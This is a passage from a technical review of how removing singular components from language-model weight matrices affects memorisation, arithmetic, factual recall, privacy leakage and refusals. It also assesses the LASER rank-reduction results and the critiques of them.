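| SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |

SVD truncation reduced recitation of quotations almost as much as the curvature edit. The two methods differed by about seven exact recitations out of 512 quotations, and SVD had slightly lower perplexity. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, where the model recited 27.7% of quotations exactly after the edit and 39.6% after SVD truncation, with similar perplexity.

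Exact recitation falls furthest partly because it is an unusually strict test. A model that gets each token right 93% of the time will get all 48 right only about 3% of the time. But the losses went well beyond occasional errors. After the curvature edit, the average distance between the model's continuation and the original passage was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Some of that distance may come from a single early error that changes the rest of the continuation.

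The choice of ranking mattered more in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong. The model originally reproduced 81.6% of the wrong labels, and both edits cut this to 3.5%. The curvature edit raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, while SVD truncation raised it only to 67.8%. The way components are ranked can therefore affect how much general ability remains, even when the same amount of memorisation is removed.

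### Which abilities survived

Merullo and colleagues then ran the curvature-edited 7B model on a wide range of tests:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

These ability tests did not include the SVD-truncated model. Its recitation and perplexity results were similar, so a similar ability profile is plausible but not established.

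Merullo and colleagues tested the model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with and without a relevant Wikipedia page. After the edit, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% without the page, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. The edit impaired recall of stored facts more than the ability to find answers in a supplied text.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on the chief executives of companies. The ordering by frequency is approximate, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The result appears to conflict with LASER, a method that improved answers about rare facts by truncating selected matrices.

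#### Correct reasoning with a wrong sum

On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the edit reduced accuracy from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models produced word-for-word the same reasoning up to the final sum, correctly calculating 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then writing 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the correct total, 260, but the edited model gave 220.

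The results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fit this pattern. The average kept 95% of its original value, which hides large losses on tasks with numbers:

| Task | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% |
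| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

Some of the apparent robustness comes from tasks that the original model couldn't do. When it had to track three, five or seven objects as they changed places, it scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2%. Guessing gives about 33%, 20% and 14%, so truncation could hardly lower its scores.

The improvement on Boolean expressions is also weak evidence of better reasoning. In an example from Merullo and colleagues, the edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as false, but it grouped the terms in the wrong order and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, when it is false. It reached the right answer only because it then combined this result with "False" using "and".

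Merullo and colleagues suggest two reasons why arithmetic is fragile. The model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may have a precise general procedure that relies on directions most text doesn't use. They found that both simple sums and memorised passages activated low-curvature directions more strongly than ordinary text did. This finding helps predict which tasks the edit will harm, but it is consistent with both explanations.

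Other methods treat low-curvature directions as safe to change. *CrispEdit* (2026) restricts edits to these directions to protect a model's existing abilities, and *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same for learning and unlearning. The losses in arithmetic and rare facts suggest that this protection is limited, because curvature averaged over text gives little weight to an ability that few passages need. Small updates may still be much safer than deletion, because the bound on damage in *CurvDelta* depends on the size of the change as well as on the curvature.

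### Weakening the MLP layers as a whole

If MLP layers store facts, weakening them should harm recall more than reasoning. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, tested this in a model they designed for the purpose. Its MLP layers receive only the embedding of the current token, so their output for a given token is the same in every context. Jaiswal and colleagues gradually scaled down that output in a version with 1 billion parameters.

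At half strength, accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 36.1% to 10.9%. Jaiswal and colleagues count this test as recall, along with the school science questions in ARC-Easy. They count HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and BoolQ as reasoning, and these fell much less. Several of them had little room to fall, however:

| Test | Full strength | Half strength | Score without ability | Margin kept |
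|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.6% | 31.7% | 25% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | 37.2% | 33.0% | 25% | 65% |
| PIQA | 70.2% | 68.0% | 50% | 89% |
| WinoGrande | 52.3% | 50.1% | 50% | Too small to measure |
| BoolQ | 62.1% | 61.3% | 62% (always "yes") | None to lose |

The tests that remain usable still support the conclusion, since ARC-Easy lost far more of its margin than HellaSwag or PIQA. But this result follows partly from the model's design. An MLP layer without access to the context can't combine information from different parts of a question, so only attention can do so.

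LAMBADA is also a doubtful test of recall, because its passages are chosen so that people need the whole context to guess the last word. Its accuracy can fall almost to zero, whereas random guessing keeps accuracy on the multiple-choice tests well above that. Scaling also differs from truncation, because it weakens leading and trailing components by the same proportion.

### Why other compression methods seem to harm reasoning most

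von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared pruning, quantisation and distillation on more than 40 datasets, and found that compressed models kept knowledge better than reasoning. They didn't test SVD truncation.

Compressing Llama-3.1-8B lowered its reasoning score more than its knowledge score. When the pruning method Wanda set half the weights to zero, choosing those that were small or had weak inputs, the model kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score. Minitron-Width, a distilled model about half the size, kept 95% of the knowledge score and 61% of the reasoning score. The gap was smaller with 4-bit GPTQ quantisation, which kept almost all of the knowledge score and 81% of the reasoning score.

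Much of the disagreement with Merullo and colleagues comes from how the two groups label their tests. Two of the three reasoning tests that von Rad and colleagues use in *UNICOMP* are GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. Merullo and colleagues class GSM8K as arithmetic, and they too found large losses in arithmetic. The abilities that held up in their experiment were mainly non-numerical logic, which the *UNICOMP* reasoning tests barely cover. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande count as knowledge in *UNICOMP* but as reasoning in *MemoryLLM*.

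#### Multiple-choice scoring

Von Rad and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests, while the models had to write out their answers to GSM8K and MATH-500. Guessing props up the first kind of score but contributes almost nothing to the second. Correcting for it changes the results for Llama-3.1-8B after Wanda pruning:

| Test | Original | Pruned | Share of score kept | Share of margin over guessing kept |
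|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.1% | 68.2% | 86% | 80% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 61.4% | 40.6% | 66% | 43% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 33.3% | 23.3% | 70% | None |
| GSM8K | 76.8% | 19.5% | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.6% | 25% | 25% |

The pruned model lost more than half its margin on MMLU, the broadest test of factual knowledge in the group. It did no better than guessing on GPQA-Diamond. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that GPQA-Diamond seemed the most robust of the reasoning tests because it is multiple-choice.

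The correction narrows but does not close the gap between knowledge and maths. Minitron-Width kept 91% of its MMLU margin above chance, but only 67% of its GSM8K score and 41% of its MATH-500 score. Even a corrected multiple-choice score only measures whether a model can recognise an answer, whereas TriviaQA without a source, which Merullo and colleagues used, requires the model to produce one.

#### The length of the answer

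A long solution gives errors more chances to occur. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a ten-step solution correctly about 90% of the time. If compression lowers its accuracy per step to 95%, that figure drops to 60%, while accuracy on a one-step question falls by only four percentage points. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that errors build up this way even under quantisation.

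Output length can't explain the losses after the curvature edit, though. Merullo and colleagues also tested addition and subtraction of two-digit numbers, which have short answers, and accuracy fell by at least a quarter. The edited model wrote out its reasoning on Boolean expressions and still kept its score. In the sheep problem, it followed a correct chain of steps and then got a single addition wrong.

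#### How much of the model changes

Merullo and colleagues changed six matrices in three layers, while von Rad and colleagues compressed whole models. Changing more of the model could extend the damage from specialised skills to general reasoning.

Differences between models give some support to this explanation. Qwen-2.5-7B lost much less than Llama-3.1-8B under the same Wanda pruning. It kept 90% of its MMLU margin and 87% of its GSM8K score, so the gap between knowledge and school maths almost disappeared, but it still lost nearly half its score on the harder problems in MATH-500. Model size also matters. Pruning half the weights cut the GSM8K score of the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) from 41.3% to 4.8%, while the 14-billion-parameter version fell only from 89.3% to 79.0%.

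Von Rad and colleagues also tested this more directly by pruning about 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights in one part of the model at a time. When they pruned only MLP layers, the model kept 97% of its knowledge score but only 12% of its reasoning score. Taken at face value, this would mean even a limited edit to MLP layers destroys reasoning.

The lightly pruned model's result is hard to believe, because pruning half of all the weights left 40% of the reasoning score. Even if the model got every problem in the other two tests wrong, its GPQA-Diamond score would be below 12%, whereas guessing would give about 25%. The model may not have given its answers in a form that could be graded, or the evaluation may have gone wrong.

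#### The calibration text

Part of the reasoning loss depends on the calibration text. SparseGPT, another pruning method, normally uses web text. Von Rad and colleagues replaced this with training examples from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The change raised the pruned Llama-3.1-8B's score from 36.9% to 55.0% on GSM8K and from 48.3% to 56.9% on MMLU.

The new calibration text came from the same sources as some of the tests, so the gain may not carry over fully to other kinds of reasoning. The result still matters for whitened truncation, because if the calibration text contains no arithmetic, directions that serve only arithmetic will look unimportant. The compressed model can then lose arithmetic because of the choice of calibration text, as well as because the ability is inherently fragile.

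### Evidence from SVD truncation itself

Tests of models that have actually lost singular components don't yet give a clear order. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) includes scores for LLaMA-7B compressed with whitened truncation, the method of Wang and colleagues. Moving from 80% to 60% of parameters kept had these effects:

| Test | 80% kept | 60% kept | Guessing | Margin kept between the two levels |
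|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 64.0% | 47.3% | 25% | 57% |
| PIQA | 69.9% | 61.2% | 50% | 56% |
| HellaSwag | 43.3% | 32.5% | 25% | 41% |
| WinoGrande | 65.7% | 55.4% | 50% | 34% |
| MathQA | 23.2% | 22.7% | 20% | Too small to measure |

Under whitened truncation, the science questions in ARC-Easy held up at least as well as the tests that Jaiswal and colleagues classify as reasoning. They found the reverse, although whitened truncation changes attention as well as MLP layers. MathQA can't show whether arithmetic was lost early, because the model already scored close to chance on it with 80% of its parameters kept. Plain SVD truncation is even less informative, because at 80% kept the model already scored close to chance on WinoGrande (51.2%) and PIQA (54.1%).

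*Beyond Variance* (2026) finds that SVD compression damages factual recall while preserving syntax. It proposes using Fisher information instead of variance to choose which directions to keep. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, this method scored 50.4%, compared with 42.8% for SVD. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard was smaller, from 41.2% to 45.5%. Choosing directions by variance seems to discard factual knowledge that a better choice could keep. But the larger gain on LAMA doesn't prove that factual recall suffered the larger loss, because both comparisons are between two compressed models.

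### Privacy, robustness, ethics and fairness

Compression may affect trained behaviours, such as protecting private information, differently from ability. Von Rad and colleagues compared the two across 17 combinations of model and compression method. Models that kept more of their ability also tended to keep more of their truthfulness, robustness and ethics scores, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. The correlations were much weaker for fairness (0.36), privacy (0.33) and safety (−0.04). With only 17 cases, a moderate relationship could go undetected, but a good score on ability tests doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

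Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) ran similar tests on low-rank models in *Decomposed Trust*. They compressed Llama-2 13B with plain SVD, the Fisher-weighted method of Hsu and colleagues, and BASEL. They set the amount of compression by the sum of the singular values, so an "SVD-70" model keeps enough components to retain 70% of that sum, which is different from keeping 70% of the parameters.

Most of the experiments used the base version of Llama-2, which hasn't had the safety training given to the chat version. The results therefore show how truncation changes a model's behaviour on safety tests, but are only indirect evidence of how it affects trained safeguards.

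#### Memorised and recent private information

Truncation sharply reduced leakage of memorised private data. Asante and colleagues prompted the models with text that preceded an email address in the Enron collection of real company emails. They scored leakage as the average rate at which a model reproduced the whole address, the username or the domain. The rate fell from 3.99% in the original model to 0.11% in SVD-70 and 0.02% in SVD-50. In Qwen-2.5 7B, it fell from 0.44% to 0.003% in SVD-70 and zero in SVD-50.

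The Llama-2 baseline of 3.99% may be mislabelled, because *Decomposed Trust* elsewhere gives the same figure for a version fine-tuned on maths and a leakage rate of 1.91% for the ordinary base model. The truncated models leaked much less than either. This agrees with the loss of recitation that Merullo and colleagues found after SVD truncation, but a badly damaged model would also fail to reproduce an email address.

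Leakage of information from the current conversation went the other way. Asante and colleagues gave the models personal details such as phone numbers, then asked for them. They did this once without examples, and once after showing the model examples of refusing such requests:

| Model | Leaked, no examples | Refused, no examples | Leaked, after examples of refusal | Refused, after examples of refusal |
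|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 49.3% |
| SVD-70 | 47.3% | 0% | 23.6% | 49.0% |
| Fisher-weighted, 70 | 26.3% | 0% | 13.3% | 48.3% |
| BASEL-70 | 42.0% | 0% | 21.4% | 8.9% |

Asante and colleagues attribute the extra leakage to damaged safety mechanisms. The refusal rates fit this explanation for BASEL when it was given examples of refusal, but not for the other two methods. SVD-70 refused almost as often as the original model and still leaked seven times as much. Without examples, the original model refused only 2.4% of requests, so fewer refusals can't account for a rise in leakage of more than 40 percentage points. Most of the original model's responses neither refused nor revealed the information, and truncation seems to have turned many of these into leaks.

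The two privacy results are compatible because reproducing an address from the training data requires stored knowledge, while repeating a phone number from the conversation only requires copying. Merullo and colleagues found a similar contrast between questions with and without a source, although they used a different edit.

#### Robustness to altered inputs

Asante and colleagues measured robustness by how much accuracy fell when an attacker reworded an input while largely preserving its meaning. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the original Llama-2 13B lost 37.5 percentage points, compared with 16.4 for SVD-70 and 9.9 for SVD-50. The results varied by task and method, and with the Fisher-weighted method at 50%, the loss on a sentiment test rose from 18.8 to 30.2 points.

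A model's accuracy can fall less under attack because the model is more robust or because it is guessing on both the altered and unaltered text. *Decomposed Trust* gives the falls without the accuracy on unaltered text, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Guessing looks likely in some cases. SVD-50 scored 3.2 points higher on altered text than on unaltered text in one task, and Qwen-2.5 7B's fall in accuracy on the paired questions went from 63.4 points to 0.02 after truncation.

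Asante and colleagues propose that truncation helps by removing small singular values, which brings the largest and smallest remaining values closer together. However, truncation leaves the largest singular value unchanged, so the matrix can still amplify a change in its input by as much as before.

#### Ethical judgements and group differences

The ethics test asked whether an action was wrong or not wrong. Without examples, accuracy fell from 52.9% in the original model to 41.9% in SVD-70, 12.8% in SVD-50 and 5.0% in SVD-30. With examples, the original scored 63.1%, SVD-70 64.8%, SVD-50 56.7% and SVD-30 53.4%.

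The score of 5% in the first set suggests that the model was answering in the wrong form or systematically giving the wrong label. A loss of moral judgement is an unlikely explanation, because the original model already scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a model that had forgotten everything should still score about 50%. Examples show the model how to answer, which would explain why they restored so much of the score.

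To test fairness, Asante and colleagues had the models predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then compared how often different groups received a positive prediction. The largest difference between groups rose from 0.01% in the original model to 2.0% in SVD-70 and 3.5% in SVD-30. It was 0.02% in BASEL-50 but 8.3% in BASEL-30. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a difference of zero. The original model may have come close to doing this, in which case the increase could partly reflect more varied answers.

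#### Refusing harmful requests

Asante and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why truncation might weaken refusals. If part of the internal signal for refusing lies in trailing output directions, truncation deletes that part. Mathematically, removing more components can't shrink the deleted part, but the researchers didn't measure how much of the signal lies in those directions. Their argument resembles the broader claim that fine-tuning relies on trailing components.

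Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that in safety-trained Llama models the mechanism behind refusals survived both pruning and quantisation, although pruning weakened safety more than quantisation did. They didn't test low-rank models, so the effect of truncation on trained refusals remains open.

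## Can removing components make a model better?

Deleting most of the components of one MLP matrix can raise a model's score on a particular test. In the best-known case, it nearly doubled a model's accuracy on factual questions. But the edited model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and each task needed its own edit. Some of the gain seems to come from a change in how the model phrases or chooses its answers, and a better prompt can produce the same change.

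### The LASER experiment

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which applies plain SVD truncation, without whitening, to a single matrix in the model. Each edit has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the share of components to keep.

For each model and dataset, Sharma and colleagues tried truncating the MLP input and output matrices of every layer, one matrix at a time, to between 90% and 1% of full rank. They chose the edit with the highest accuracy on 20% of the dataset, then tested it on the other 80%. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, count nine ranks per matrix, which makes 504 possible edits for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers.

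The table shows accuracy and loss before and after the best edit. Loss is the average negative log probability of the right answer, so lower is better.

| Dataset and task | GPT-J accuracy (%) | GPT-J loss | Llama 2 7B accuracy (%) | Llama 2 7B loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (complete a fact) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 5.78 → 5.05 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 3.61 → 3.49 |
| WikidataQA (complete a fact) | 51.8 → 65.9 | 3.52 → 2.86 | 59.5 → 62.0 | 2.40 → 2.31 |
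| HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 3.40 → 3.39 | 16.5 → 17.2 | 3.15 → 2.97 |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 1.24 → 1.27 | 59.3 → 64.5 | 1.02 → 0.91 |
| TruthfulQA (true or false answers) | 54.9 → 55.6 | 1.02 → 1.01 | 50.5 → 56.2 | 0.95 → 1.04 |
| Epistemic Reasoning (does one sentence follow from another?) | 37.1 → 38.3 | 0.74 → 0.62 | 44.8 → 63.4 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| Bias in Bios (gender) | 70.9 → 97.5 | 3.86 → 4.20 | 75.5 → 88.4 | 3.48 → 2.93 |
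| Bias in Bios (profession) | 75.6 → 82.1 | 4.64 → 4.91 | 85.0 → 86.7 | 4.19 → 4.05 |

The average gain was 8.2 percentage points for GPT-J, 6.2 for Llama 2 and 3.3 for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that fills in missing words. Outside language, a small transformer trained on the puzzle game Sokoban solved 53% of its puzzles after an edit, up from 50.7%.

When Sharma and colleagues truncated an MLP input matrix in GPT-J, the model's perplexity on the Pile, the collection of text it learned from, rose from 4.8 to 5.0. Truncating an output matrix instead raised it to 4.9. Each such matrix holds only about 1% of GPT-J's parameters. The deleted components therefore helped somewhat in predicting ordinary text, even though the model answered more questions correctly without them.

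### Late layers and rare facts

Sharma and colleagues studied GPT-J on CounterFact in most detail. Heavily truncating its attention matrices had little effect. Truncating its MLP matrices hurt performance in the early layers but improved it from about layer 20 onwards, most clearly for the input matrices. The best edit kept about 40 of the 4,096 components (1%) in the last layer's MLP input matrix. As they removed more components, accuracy rose steadily and then fell, with a clear dip when they removed 99.95% and left about two.

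Llama 2 fits the pattern of the best edits being in late layers, since all eight of its best edits were in the last eight of its 32 layers. RoBERTa doesn't fit it, since five of its eight best edits were in the first four of its 12 layers. Seven of the eight also kept at least 40% of the components. Even in GPT-J, the best layer to edit for guessing gender was in the middle of the model.

To see which facts the edit recovered, Sharma and colleagues searched the Pile for documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each CounterFact question. Accuracy improved most on the facts with the fewest such documents. Sharma and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise that had been hiding weakly learned facts. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit damaged rare facts most.

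### What the trailing components contribute

Sharma and colleagues then took the questions that truncation had corrected and ran GPT-J with only the trailing components of the edited matrix. The original model had mostly answered these questions with common words such as "the" or "of". With the trailing components alone, it gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind. In their example, the model completed "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" with "Dutch", the correct answer, when using the leading components, "French" when using the trailing ones, and "the" when using the whole matrix.

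Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two groups of components favour different specific answers, so a common word can get the highest total score. Suppose the leading components add 3 to the score of "Dutch" and 2 to "the", while the trailing ones add 3 to "French" and 2 to "the". The total for "the" is then 4, while "Dutch" and "French" get 3 each. When the researchers gradually added leading components to the trailing ones, the model's answers did shift towards common words.

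However, the analysis covered only questions where deleting the trailing components had helped, so those components were bound to look harmful. The rise in perplexity suggests that these components help with other text. The scores also don't add up when the edited matrix is an input matrix, because its output passes through the nonlinear step.

Some of the benefit may come from weakening a late MLP layer by any means, rather than from separating leading components from trailing ones. Setting the smallest individual weights in late MLP matrices to zero, without any SVD, improved CounterFact accuracy by a similar amount. Removing an entire MLP layer could also improve on the original model, although truncation did better. The trailing components also can't all be noise, because *Small Singular Values Matter* finds learned information among the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

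### Word associations and context

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, propose a reason why weakening a late MLP layer might help. They distinguish two ways to predict the next word. A distributional association uses only the last word, as when "the" follows "in". In-context reasoning combines several words that may be far apart. They count factual recall, which many other researchers would call memory, as in-context reasoning because the model has to combine a subject such as "Madrid" with a relation such as "is located in".

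In their account, MLP layers learn simple word associations early in training, and attention layers learn to use the context later. Both contribute to the final prediction, so truncating an MLP layer weakens the association and the model gives the answer from the context instead.

#### The toy model

Chen, Bruna and Bietti tested this on a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences of 256 characters. One character acts as a trigger. Each sequence has a randomly chosen answer, and the character after each trigger is equally likely to be that answer or a fixed noise character. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next character.

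The noise character is the same in every sequence, so the model can learn it from the trigger alone. To find the answer, the model has to look back at what followed earlier triggers.

Within about five training steps, the model predicted the noise character almost every time. It took longer to learn to find the answer, and eventually gave the noise character a probability of about 50%, which matched the training data. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti removed the second MLP layer, the probability of the answer rose to about 98%. The second attention layer had learned to attend to places where the answer followed a trigger and to ignore places where the noise character did. Removing the first MLP layer made the model predict noise more often, so here too the benefit depended on which layer was removed.

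They also prove, for a simplified model, why the MLP layer learns the noise first. The MLP layer reads the last character, which is always the trigger, so every training example that ends in noise strengthens the same link between the trigger and the noise character. Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal. Let α be the noise rate and N the number of ordinary characters. At the same learning rate, one training step favours the noise character by about α in the MLP layer but only about α/N in attention, a difference of about 65 times for the toy model's 65 characters.

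A second proof shows that attention learns to avoid the noise character, but it assumes that this character is rarer in the text than the others. Chen, Bruna and Bietti acknowledge that the result would reverse if the noise character were more common. Since "the" is the most common word in English, the proof does not cover the case it is meant to explain.

#### Why the association could sit in a small component

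Deleting a whole MLP layer worked best in the toy model, so that experiment doesn't explain why LASER should keep the leading components. To address this, Chen, Bruna and Bietti study a single matrix trained to link each of two inputs to its own answer, with a noise output mixed in at a fixed rate. They prove that the full matrix keeps predicting noise at that rate, while a version with only the leading component predicts it less and less as training continues.

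A worked example with a noise rate of 30% shows how this happens. The leading component, of size 8, distinguishes the two inputs, adding 4 to the score of the right answer and subtracting 4 from the score of the wrong one. The other component, of size 3.6, adds 2.1 to the noise score and subtracts 1.05 from the score of each answer, whichever input is given.

| Components kept | Right answer | Noise | Wrong answer | Probability of right answer |
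|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.95 | 2.10 | −5.05 | 70% |
| Leading only | 4 | 0 | −4 | 98% |

The truncated matrix looks better only because the test counts noise as an error. In the training data, noise followed 30% of the time, so the truncated matrix predicts that data worse. The same reasoning would explain why GPT-J answered more questions correctly after LASER while its perplexity rose. "The" often follows "in", and a model that no longer predicts it has lost accurate information about English.

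#### Evidence from trained models

Chen, Bruna and Bietti looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 49.9% to "the" and 7.9% to "Spain". After they reduced the last layer's MLP input matrix to 1.25% of full rank, "the" fell to 2.7% and "Spain" rose to 30.0%.

They also used 100 sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". After 14,000 training steps, Pythia-1B gave the right name 2.3 times the probability of "the", and truncation raised this to 12.3 times. In earlier checkpoints, the order of learning matched the toy experiment, with Pythia beginning to predict "the" after about 10 steps but preferring the right name only after about 2,000.

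### Better knowledge or a different way of answering?

Predicting "the" isn't necessarily a mistake. The unedited Pythia-1B continued the sentence as "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", which names the right country. Chen, Bruna and Bietti note that ending the prompt with "in the country of" produces "Spain" without any truncation.

Sharma and colleagues let GPT-J produce only one token on CounterFact, so any answer that began with "the" was marked wrong, whatever came next. GPT-J gained 10.9 points on that test from removing components, while Llama 2, which was allowed up to ten tokens, gained 2.0. The token limit can't explain all of the difference, since GPT-J gained 14.1 points on WikidataQA with ten tokens allowed. A fairer comparison would give both models the same token limit on CounterFact.

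In six of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy improved but loss got worse. The clearest example is the gender task, where GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% but its loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20, meaning the typical probability of the right word fell from 2.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy on this task depends only on whether "male" or "female" is more likely. If the original model favoured one of the two words regardless of the biography, removing that bias would raise accuracy without making the right word more likely overall.

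On Epistemic Reasoning, the edit may have just switched the model from one fixed answer to the other. The task has two labels, and GPT-J and RoBERTa both scored exactly 37.1% before editing. Sreeram and colleagues reached 62.9% with GPT-J using a variant of LASER. GPT-J's two scores add up to 100%, as they would if it gave every question one label before the edit and the other afterwards. On TruthfulQA, RoBERTa scored 56.2% both before and after its edit, and Llama 2 rose to exactly 56.2%, so this may be the score for always giving the more common label.

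Testing on held-out questions shows that an edit works on new examples of the same task, but the search still tailors the edit to that task. Sharma and colleagues don't report how an edit chosen for one dataset affects accuracy on the other seven. The search also needs labelled answers, about 13,000 for CounterFact. Someone could instead use those answers to adjust the prompt or correct a bias towards certain labels.

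### Faster searches and newer models

Sreeram and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the LASER paper, replaced most of the search with a gradient calculation. They take the derivative of the loss with respect to each singular value, much as Abbasi and colleagues do, and add up the negative derivatives among the last 20 components of each matrix. They then test only the few matrices with the most negative totals. They treat a negative derivative as a reason to delete a component, which seems backwards, because it means that making the component larger would reduce the loss. The gradient search by itself, with the standard evaluation, gave GPT-J an average gain of 5.7 points, compared with 8.2 for the full search.

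Splitting each matrix into blocks of rows and truncating each block separately raised GPT-J's average gain to 11.9 points when combined with a full search. About 85% of the improvement over LASER came from Epistemic Reasoning, the test where always giving the same answer could explain the score.

Choosing edits with 100 examples worked about as well as using a fifth of the dataset. On CounterFact, GPT-J scored 23.2% with 100 examples and 24.0% with the larger set. Sreeram and colleagues conclude that the edit mainly adapts the model to the style of the prompt, which takes few examples to learn. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that truncation uncovers much hidden knowledge.

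In *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026) choose matrices without using gradients. They measure the average cosine similarity between a component's outputs for different tokens, and look for matrices whose trailing components have less similar outputs than the matrix as a whole. All of a single component's outputs lie along one line, so for one component this measures only how often two tokens' projections onto its input direction have the same sign.

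Their search is about 37 times faster than LASER's on GPT-J. It found the same CounterFact edit that Sharma and colleagues did, with the same 24.0% accuracy, so the original result is reproducible. Its average gain is 11.3 points, compared with 8.2 for LASER, but the difference disappears when Epistemic Reasoning is left out of the average.

Huang and colleagues also tested newer models, including Gemma 4 from 2026, but their comparison across models uses only Epistemic Reasoning:

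| Model | Original accuracy | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | 55.1% | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.3% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2 57B | 39.9% | 62.1% |

The GPT-J results suggest that always giving the more common label would score about 62.9%. If so, six of the seven edited models did worse than that, and Llama 2 did only 0.6 points better. The large gains in the table are therefore weak evidence that truncation improved reasoning.

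Other follow-ups add little evidence. Alappat's *Extending Applications of Layer Selecting Rank Reduction* found gains on some tasks, such as sentiment analysis, in a version of BERT trained on several tasks. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name "Tensor LASER" for a compression method. No one seems to have published a replication of the full CounterFact experiment on a model newer than Llama 2.

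Chen, Bruna and Bietti provide the most informative test on newer models. They kept 2% of the components in one late MLP output matrix and measured accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% | 72.2% | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| Phi-3, truncated | 66.1% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 82.3% |
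| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truncated | 46.1% | 50.7% | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% | 74.7% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truncated | 73.6% | 75.6% | 77.7% | 77.0% |

Truncation helped all three models with one or two examples and hurt all three with four or eight. Only Phi-3's gain with one example was large, and the gains of about one point on the Llama models could be chance. Chen, Bruna and Bietti suggest that truncation removes misleading word associations. Extra examples may also counter these associations by showing the model what kind of answer to give, in which case truncation would only do harm. Every model reached its highest score without truncation, using four or eight examples.

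## Does a small singular value mark an unimportant component?

A small singular value does not reliably mean that a component is unimportant. In one Pythia model, deleting the tenth of MLP components with the smallest singular values did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle, although deleting the tenth with the largest did the most damage. In the matrix that turns a model's final state into predictions, deleting the components with the smallest singular values did more damage than deleting random directions. Both results count against an older proposal to treat small singular values as noise left over from before training.

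### The spectrum of a random matrix

Training starts from matrices of random numbers, so a random matrix is a natural baseline for judging what training has changed. The Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, describes the singular values of a large matrix whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and the same standard deviation s. If the matrix is m by n, and n is at least as large as m, its singular values fill a band between two edges:

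lower edge = s(√n − √m)

upper edge = s(√n + √m)

MLP matrices are not square, so even their smallest singular values start well above zero, whereas a square matrix has some near zero before training begins. In a random 4,096 by 11,008 matrix whose entries have standard deviation s, the singular values run from about 41s to 169s, so the smallest is about a quarter of the largest. A singular value near zero in a trained matrix of this shape is therefore as clear a departure from randomness as a very large one.

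### Deleting everything that looks random

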